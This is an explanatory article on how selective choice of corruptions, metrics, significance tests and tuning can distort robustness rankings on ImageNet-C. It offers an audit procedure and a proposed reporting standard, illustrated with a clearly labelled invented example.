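Reporting only the benchmark's digital family puts ResNet-18 ahead of VGG-19. Counting brightness as a digital corruption, as the 2023 survey does, puts VGG-19 back ahead. Selecting glass blur, elastic transformation and pixelation could also seem principled, because all three disturb the fine arrangement of pixels.

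There are 455 ways to choose three of the 15 corruptions. ResNet-18 wins on 33 of them, VGG-19 wins on 413, and they tie on the other 9. Of the 33 reversals, one contains all three of the corruptions that favour ResNet-18, 31 contain two of them, and one contains only pixelation, with defocus blur and JPEG compression. (With unrounded CEs, the ties and some of the closest results could change.)

Three corruptions picked at random would therefore reverse the ranking about 7% of the time, but an author who picked them after seeing the table could always reverse it.

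Changing the metric also reverses the ranking, even when every corruption is included. VGG-19 has a clean error of 25.8%, compared with 30.2% for ResNet-18, so its error can rise further. Its relative mCE is about 111 and ResNet-18's is about 104 (calculated from the rounded CEs and AlexNet's errors), so a paper could truthfully report either network as "more robust" depending on the metric it chose.

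### Searching many cells for a significant result

Selection can also take the form of a significance test in every cell. Suppose two models are equally good and a researcher compares them in all 75 cells, calling a difference significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. On average, 75 × 0.05 = 3.75 cells will pass by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

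$$1-0.95^{75}\approx 0.98$$

A paper that highlighted only the significant cells would almost always have something to highlight.

In practice, the 75 cells are correlated, because they all contain the same photographs and each model's results come from the same trained weights. Neighbouring severities of one corruption are also similar, as are related corruptions such as Gaussian and shot noise. Correlation doesn't change the average of 3.75 false positives, but it makes them occur in groups. Many comparisons will have none, and a few will have a whole block, such as all the noise cells at high severity. Such a block looks like strong evidence for a real effect, but it may come from a single lucky training run.

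The simplest solution is to choose one main result in advance, such as the average error over all 75 cells, and test only that. The researcher can still describe the individual cells, but claiming significance for them requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/75, or about 0.0007. It limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tests are correlated. The invented comparison in the last section, with a *p*-value of about 0.03, would not be significant under this correction. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/75, the next with 0.05/74, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods are stricter than necessary when the cells are strongly correlated.

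A permutation test accounts for the correlations. For each photograph, the researcher tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two models' results on that photograph in all 75 cells. The researcher then divides the gain in each cell by its standard error and records the largest value. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the maximum tends to be when the models are interchangeable. An actual gain counts as significant only if the gain divided by its standard error exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method requires a saved prediction for every image. Like the paired comparison in the last section, it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

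Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) note in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the right statistical test depends on the claim. For a claim that a model is better on every dataset, they point to separate tests with a correction for multiple comparisons. For a claim about the average, they describe a recommendation to use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each dataset as one observation. Treating each ImageNet-C corruption this way is risky, because the three noise corruptions are similar and don't provide three independent observations.

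### Tuning on the reported corruptions

A paper can report all 75 cells and still be selective if its authors used the same cells to choose the method's settings. Suppose they try eight equally good learning rates, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the eight scores will average about 1.4 points better than the true level. A comparison model with only one setting doesn't benefit from this selection, so the paper will report a gain even if the method does nothing.

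The 2019 protocol's remedy is to tune on the four held-out corruptions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* followed this protocol for test-time adaptation, using those four to choose settings such as the learning rate and reporting results on the other 15.

One of their comparisons suggests that choices made on held-out corruptions can carry over to the reported ones. Robust pseudo-labelling trains a model on its own predicted labels, with a loss that tolerates some wrong ones. On three networks, it beat entropy minimization (the principle behind TENT) by 0.9 to 1.1 mCE points on the held-out corruptions and by 1.0 to 1.1 points on the 15 reported ones. But on CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimization had the lower error, 8.5% against 9.0%, so the best choice for one benchmark may not be the best for another.

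Some held-out corruptions also resemble the test corruptions. Speckle noise is similar to the three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur, so the result may still overstate how well a method handles unfamiliar corruptions.

Tuning is especially difficult in test-time adaptation because a deployed system has no labels with which to compare settings. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for seven methods on five datasets. They compared several ways of choosing settings without test labels against an "oracle" that uses all the test labels to find the best setting. The table shows some ImageNet-C accuracies for TENT and EATA, in per cent. The unadapted ResNet-50 scored 17.97%.

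| How the researchers chose the settings | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|
| All test labels (the oracle) | 31.37 | 35.98 |
| Labels for 100 test images | 30.29 | 32.25 |
| Best accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.08 | 14.60 |
| Best accuracy on the source data after adaptation | 27.98 | 28.87 |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies of an image | 29.79 | 23.39 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.52 | 1.96 |

EATA leads TENT by 4.6 points when settings are chosen using the test labels, but trails it by 16.5 points and does worse than no adaptation when they are chosen on CIFAR-100-C. A paper that tuned both methods on the test labels would therefore report an advantage for EATA that a user might not get. EATA also had 16 settings to choose from, compared with 8 for TENT, and Cygert and colleagues warn that oracle selection can favour methods with more settings.

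Choosing settings by lowest entropy fails because TENT and EATA already minimize entropy, and a model can reach a very low entropy by confidently giving the same answer for every image. Choosing with labels for just 100 test images was much more reliable, and in most of the experiments it led to settings within about 1 point of the oracle. A researcher who has such labels should leave those images out of the final score.

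A whole field can also tune to a benchmark over time, because each group builds on methods that scored well. Dehghani and colleagues cite reassuring evidence that models ranked consistently on a new test set for ordinary ImageNet. The evidence for corruptions is less clear. All the augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested did worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, but this could be because the augmentations resemble the original corruptions, even without any tuning.

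### What other fields have measured

Researchers in other areas have measured how much the choice of tests can change a ranking. Dehghani and colleagues averaged the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, over every possible set of four tasks. Six different models ranked first across the 70 sets.

They found a similar problem when they evaluated 32 models on a vision benchmark with 19 tasks. The tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of scene structure. A different model scored best in each group. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any single task.

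These studies changed the set of tasks without trying to favour a particular model. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the subset of datasets that made each model look best. They tested 13 forecasting models on 13 datasets (their table lists 14) and ranked the models by percentage error on different subsets.

With three datasets, seven of the 13 models could come first and 12 could reach the top three. With four, a common number in forecasting papers, six could come first and ten could reach the top three. With six, ten could still reach the top three. These figures show what a determined author could do by choosing datasets, but they don't measure how often authors do it. Roque and colleagues define cherry-picking broadly, as a "deliberate or random" choice of datasets that may be unrepresentative, so their term covers some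 choices that don't count as selective reporting here.

Even a useless method can look good if researchers choose which datasets to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows this with a deliberately bad method for comparing time series, which throws away the first quarter of each series. The method does poorly on the whole archive but beats the baseline on all 20 datasets selected for the paper. The paper adds that an outsider can't tell whether researchers chose such a subset fairly before computing any results.

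The same exercise is less concerning for the seven networks in the main 2019 table. ResNet-50 has the lowest CE on all 15 corruptions, so no choice of corruptions can put another network first. Only VGG-19 with batch normalization and ResNet-18 can come second. Selection can mislead most when models perform similarly, as a new method and its comparison model often do.

Researchers sometimes need a smaller benchmark to save computation. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats this as finding a subset that preserves the full ranking of models. For corruptions, a researcher could choose such a subset using existing models, then fix it before testing the new method.

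### How common is it in corruption research?

No one appears to have measured how often papers on corruption robustness report their results selectively. The available counts, including those from the 2023 survey, are of incomplete reporting. Cygert and colleagues also cite 11 papers on test-time adaptation, including one by members of their own group, that list their final settings without explaining how those settings were chosen.

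Missing information makes selection hard to detect, but it isn't evidence that selection took place. Authors also leave out results because of page limits, computing costs or the conventions of earlier papers. Dehghani and colleagues write that researchers often leave out unsuccessful experiments to avoid negative reviews, but give no count.

Researchers could test for selection directly by downloading the models from papers that reported only some corruptions and testing them on the rest. Consistently smaller gains on the omitted corruptions would suggest selection, although they wouldn't reveal the motive. The researchers would also have to allow for differences between corruptions. For instance, a paper about noise should show larger gains on noise even if its authors chose the subset in advance.

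### Auditing a paper

A reader can check a paper for selective reporting in five steps, illustrated here with *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026). The paper compares ZACH-ViT, a small vision transformer, with three other small models on seven medical image datasets, with five training runs per model.

**1. A reader can count the missing cells** by multiplying the numbers of corruptions, severity levels and datasets, then comparing the result with the number of cells reported in the paper and its files. ZACH-ViT's test has five corruptions at three levels on seven datasets, which makes 105 cells per model, but the tables contain seven corruption averages per model, one for each dataset. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero acknowledge that these averages don't isolate the source of each difference in performance.

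Readers can sometimes recover part of what a paper leaves out. Suppose a paper reports an mCE of 70 over 15 corruptions but prints only 12 of the CEs, with an average of 66. The other three must average (15 × 70 − 12 × 66)/3 = 86. If the paper gives no overall average, readers can still calculate how bad the missing results would have to be to cancel the gain. An average gain of 3 points on ten corruptions would disappear if the other five got worse by an average of 6 points.

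Leaving out failed runs can also inflate average accuracy. If four runs have accuracies of 49%, 50%, 50% and 51% and a fifth collapses to 1%, the average is 50% without the failure and about 40% with it. Nießl and colleagues found that many benchmark studies don't report how they handled such failures.

**2. Unexplained subsets.** Authors should give a reason for their choice of corruptions that doesn't depend on the results, and they should use the same list in every table. The ZACH-ViT paper tests noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and cutout, which hides part of the image. Its introduction names all of these as realistic faults in medical imaging, which is a reasonable justification. The paper doesn't explain why it uses this list instead of the MedMNIST-C benchmark, which it cites.

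Public code and earlier versions of a paper can help readers work out when the reported corruptions were chosen. If the code runs 15 corruptions but the paper reports eight, the reader has good reason to ask the authors for the other seven.

**3. Check for a changed metric.** A paper may use a different metric from earlier work, or switch metrics between its own tables. Recalculating the result with another reasonable metric shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. For ZACH-ViT, three summaries of the corruption results give three different winners:

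| Summary | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank over the seven datasets | ZACH-ViT | 1.57, against 2.00 for TransMIL |
| Mean score (calculated from the paper's table) | TransMIL | 0.472, against 0.468 for ZACH-ViT |
| Share of clean performance retained | ABMIL | 0.96, against 0.92 for ZACH-ViT |

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero have a good reason to prefer ranks, because the datasets use two different scores that don't average well. But a rank ignores the size of a difference. On one dataset, ZACH-ViT beats TransMIL by 0.775 to 0.774, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. If that result went the other way, the mean ranks would be 1.71 and 1.86. The paper does report ABMIL's better retention and warns against overinterpreting small differences.

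**4. The comparison model should be strong.** Its clean and corrupted errors should be close to the best published results for the same architecture. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* gives an example. An earlier paper had used adaptation to lower a network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 35.7% to 24.4%, a gain of 11.3 points. In the new study, the same architecture reached 18.6% error without adaptation, and the study's best adaptation method lowered that by only 0.6 points.

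A method that starts from a weak baseline can still reach a good final result. In another comparison from the same study, an earlier method had lowered the error from 42.4% to 10.6%, while the new study started at 25.5% but reached only 12.9%. The earlier method's 31.8-point gain owed a lot to its weak baseline, but its final model was still better.

Unequal tuning can also worsen a comparison model's results. According to the same study, a paper introducing a rival to TENT ran TENT with its default settings on a new dataset, and proper tuning would probably have improved TENT's result.

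**5. How did the authors select the plots?** The ZACH-ViT paper includes plots of performance against severity that it calls "representative." Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero write that the plots are meant to show that ZACH-ViT's good results appear across several families of corruptions and don't come from averaging alone. They don't intend the plots as a claim that ZACH-ViT wins at every severity level.

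With five corruptions and seven datasets, there are 35 possible plots, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them. Suppose that all four models were equally good and their rankings in the 35 plots were independent. The chance of finding at least one plot for every corruption in which a given model came first would be

$$\left(1-0.75^{7}\right)^{5}\approx 0.49$$

The chance of finding, for every corruption, at least one plot in which the model came first or second would be about 96%. Favourable examples from all five corruptions are therefore weak evidence that a model is good across all of them. This calculation doesn't show that Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero chose favourable plots, and the complete averages in their table don't depend on the selection. But to check whether the printed plots are representative, a reader would need all 35 plots or a selection rule fixed in advance.

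## A reporting standard that makes gains comparable

Readers can audit a paper like this only if its authors have published enough detail. Several groups have tried to get more authors to do this by providing shared test code, a public leaderboard or guidelines on what to publish.

### Shared test code

Wang and colleagues found the published results too inconsistent to compare, so they released their own test program, CorruptionBenchCV. It runs a model on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which a corruption changes from frame to frame. It always uses AlexNet as the reference model.

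Testing on several benchmarks also shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of corruptions. The 2024 version of the survey has results for 24 checkpoints trained only on ImageNet. Among them, a different transformer has the lowest mCE on each of three benchmarks: MViTv2-L on ImageNet-C (41.91), MaxViT-L on ImageNet-C-bar (36.68) and VOLO-D5 on ImageNet-3DCC (43.35).

However, the survey's tables give only averages for each benchmark, and one of those three results looks doubtful. MaxViT-L has the lowest mCE on ImageNet-C-bar, 36.68, but its average accuracy there is 70.76%, below MViTv2-L's 71.25%. Other models with about the same accuracy have mCEs between 38 and 39, so 36.68 may be a misprint. Readers could check this quickly if they had the model's errors on the ten corruptions. Shared code makes the calculation consistent, but authors still have to publish the per-corruption errors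 used in it.

### A public leaderboard

RobustBench goes further than shared code because its organisers, Croce and colleagues, test the models themselves. They require a public paper and the model's weights for each entry. They accept entries without weights only temporarily, mark them as unverified and may remove them later. On ImageNet-C, every model classifies the same 5,000 photographs, and the organisers publish the list of photographs.

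They also fix the software versions, because changing the versions of two libraries changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or 8 of the 5,000 images. Small discrepancies remain. For example, the documentation lists an ordinary ResNet-50's clean accuracy as 76.52% in the ImageNet table for adversarial attacks and 76.72% in the one for corruptions.

RobustBench ranks models by average accuracy over the 75 cells, whatever their architecture. The top ImageNet-C model in the documentation is DeiT-B, a vision transformer, with 67.55%, while the best ResNet-50 has 53.28%. The ranking is useful for finding the most robust model available for download, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a training method.

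The rules also exclude any model that runs an optimisation loop while it predicts. Such loops make adversarial attacks difficult to compute, which is a good reason to exclude these models from the adversarial leaderboards. Corruptions involve no attacker, but the same rule still applies and excludes test-time adaptation methods such as TENT. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions could discourage some research and name test-time adaptation as a possible extension.

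The leaderboard's documentation lists adversarially trained models from 2024, but the newest models in its three corruption tables are from 2022. Anyone who needs a strong current model for comparison will probably have to test one.

### Breakdowns and individual results

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, proposed guidelines for the whole field. One of their examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They make four recommendations:

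1. Break results down by the features likely to affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Design benchmarks that vary these features systematically.
3. Publish every recorded result for every test item.
4. Publish the labels and other information about each item.

ImageNet-C already largely meets the second and fourth, since its labels are public and each image has a known corruption and severity level. Corruption papers therefore mainly need to follow the first and third.

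Few researchers published such detail when Burnell and colleagues made their proposal. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They point to HELM as a good example, a benchmark for language models whose developers released the results for each test item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that everyone should release item-level results by default. They built an archive called OpenEval with 10 million responses to 155,000 test items, all in the same format.

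Two recent proposals deal with other parts of the problem. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends publishing results for subgroups and pre-registering studies, which means writing down how a study will be run and what will be reported before it starts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information about models, benchmarks and test runs into one record, with signals for reproducibility, completeness, provenance and the comparability of scores. Its monitoring tool covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models. A tool like this could flag that two mCEs have different reference models, but only if the authors named those models.

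*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government evaluators, also recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

All of this is voluntary. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 guidelines, told the Santa Fe Institute that new publication practices can't do everything, because so much AI development happens in industry. She suggested that a next step could be regulatory approval, like that for medical products. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Companies that have to comply with it, or with the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on the robustness of neural networks, can check the current texts for any specific reporting requirements.

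### A minimum record

The record below applies these proposals to corruption robustness and adds the checks from earlier sections. It is not an official standard. The entries describe a hypothetical method that adds uniform noise to the training images of a ResNet-50.

| What to record | Entry for the invented method |
|---|---|
| Test images | Released ImageNet-C files; 50,000 images per cell; no resizing |
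| Corruptions and severity levels | All 15 corruptions at severities 1 to 5, plus clean images |
| Models and training data | ResNet-50 with and without the method; both trained from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs; all weights available for download |
| Overlap between training and test | The uniform noise resembles the three noise corruptions; training includes no brightness or contrast changes |
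| Adaptation | None; the model classifies each image separately with fixed weights |
| Tuning | On the four held-out corruptions; six settings each for the method and the comparison model |
| Reference model | AlexNet, with its 15 mean errors |
| Training runs | Five per model, with different seeds; no failed runs |
| Main result | Change in average error over all 75 cells, chosen before testing |
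| Exclusions | None; the plan, published before the first test, allowed none |
| Software | Library versions and numerical precision (32-bit) |
| Results file | Number of errors in every cell for all ten checkpoints (760 rows), plus every prediction (about 76 megabytes) |

If a problem such as a damaged file turns up after testing begins, the authors can still exclude a cell, but they should give the reason and report the main result with and without that cell.

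The next table shows the invented results, averaged over the five runs and the five severity levels. The margins are at the 95% level, and those for individual corruptions include a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons.

| Corruption | Comparison model: error (%) | New method: error (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 23.9 | 24.5 | +0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 71 | 57 | −14 ± 1.6 |
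| Shot noise | 73 | 59 | −14 ± 1.7 |
| Impulse noise | 77 | 62 | −15 ± 1.9 |
| Defocus blur | 62 | 59 | −3 ± 1.0 |
| Glass blur | 74 | 68 | −6 ± 1.3 |
| Motion blur | 61 | 60 | −1 ± 1.2 |
| Zoom blur | 64 | 64 | 0 ± 1.1 |
| Snow | 68 | 66 | −2 ± 0.9 |
| Frost | 62 | 61 | −1 ± 1.3 |
| Fog | 54 | 59 | +5 ± 1.4 |
| Brightness | 32 | 34 | +2 ± 0.6 |
| Contrast | 61 | 67 | +6 ± 1.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 55 | 53 | −2 ± 0.8 |
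| Pixelation | 55 | 51 | −4 ± 2.1 |
| JPEG compression | 47 | 44 | −3 ± 1.1 |
| **Mean of all 15** | 61.1 | 57.6 | −3.5 ± 0.5 |

Normalized by AlexNet's errors from the 2019 results, the mCE falls from 77.0 to 73.0. A typical abstract would therefore read, "Our method improves the corruption robustness of ResNet-50, lowering its mCE by 4 points."

The full record supports a more useful claim:

> On the released ImageNet-C files, our method lowers ResNet-50's average error by 3.5 points. The error falls by 14 to 15 points on the three noise corruptions, which resemble our training noise, and by an average of 0.75 points on the other twelve. Within those twelve, it rises by 6 points on contrast, 5 on fog and 2 on brightness, and we found no clear change on motion blur, zoom blur or frost. Error on clean images rises by 0.6 points.

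The results file adds the error at each severity level. For example, the error on contrast might rise by 1 point at severity 1 but by 12 points at severity 5.

Readers can also use the record to estimate the effect on their own images. For a harbour camera, suppose that half of the degraded pictures have fog, a quarter have low contrast and a quarter have Gaussian noise. If severity levels are equally common, the expected change in error is

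$$0.5\times5+0.25\times6+0.25\times(-14)=+0.5$$

The method would make this camera slightly worse, despite the 4-point improvement in mCE.

### What the record costs

A full test takes 3.75 million classifications per checkpoint, or 37.5 million for the ten in the example. Training for 90 epochs on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images means processing about 115 million images, and training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it. A full test therefore adds about 1% to the computation needed to train each checkpoint.

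Computing time is a stronger objection for researchers who test large downloaded models without training them, or who test methods that train while they predict. They can use 5,000 photographs in every cell, as RobustBench does. This cuts the number of predictions by 90%, to 375,000 per checkpoint, and keeps every corruption and severity level.

Testing on 5,000 photographs instead of all 50,000 makes sampling margins about three times as wide. On RobustBench's ImageNet-C leaderboard, the two best ResNet-50s have average accuracies of 53.28% and 52.90%. Suppose the difference between their average results on a photograph has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across photographs. The margin for comparing them on 5,000 photographs would then be about 0.55 points, so the gap of 0.38 points could be due to chance. With all 50,000 photographs, the margin would be about 0.18 points. A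 sample of 5,000 also has only about five photographs per class, too few to show which kinds of object a model fails on.

A single sample could also be unusual. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of shortened tests for social bias, uses five fixed subsets at each of two sizes to check whether the conclusions depend on which items remain. Five separate samples of 5,000 photographs would still take half as many predictions as a full ImageNet-C test, so researchers could run this check on one pair of models and use a single sample for the rest.

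Publishing the files costs little money. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, its downloadable models took up about 24 gigabytes on a storage plan that cost two dollars a month. Cleaning and documenting results is a bigger burden. Burnell and colleagues add that many researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up work first. They suggest giving each set of results an identifier that others can cite, so that its creators get credit, and note that funders could make publication a condition of their grants.

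Page limits are a weaker objection, because the long tables can go in an appendix or an online file. But the losses on contrast and fog belong in the main text next to the gains.

Detailed results also contain more chance patterns, so the invented record has corrected margins and a main result chosen in advance. Burnell and colleagues recommend similar precautions, along with large, varied test sets.

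### When the standard set doesn't fit

Some tasks need their own set of corruptions. *RobustSpring* tests models that estimate movement or depth from video and pairs of cameras. Its 20 corruptions have to be consistent over time, between the two cameras and with the depth of the scene. If a program added rain to each frame separately, for example, the drops would jump around at random instead of falling, and a model that tracks movement would face a problem that real rain doesn't cause.

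The same record works for such a benchmark, with a new list of corruptions, published settings for each severity level and an explanation of how those settings were chosen. Readers could then compare papers that used the benchmark with each other.

### When everyone tunes to the standard

A fixed benchmark also encourages researchers to develop methods that do well on it and little else. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to RobustBench, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. But they still sorted the leaderboard by ImageNet-C accuracy, so anyone who wanted first place had a reason to keep tuning to ImageNet-C.

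It is safer to standardise what papers report and let the corruptions change. A paper could report results on ImageNet-C, for comparison with earlier work, and on a newer benchmark that its authors named in advance and didn't use for tuning. If a method gains 4 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the newer benchmark, readers will see that the improvement doesn't carry over to the new corruptions.

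Leaderboard organisers could also keep a few corruptions secret and replace them every year. RobustBench already collects model weights, so its organisers could run such a test without revealing the images. Publishing individual results would need more care than for ImageNet-C, whose images and labels are already public. The organisers could release the secret images and all the predictions when they retire each set, so that other groups could check the results.
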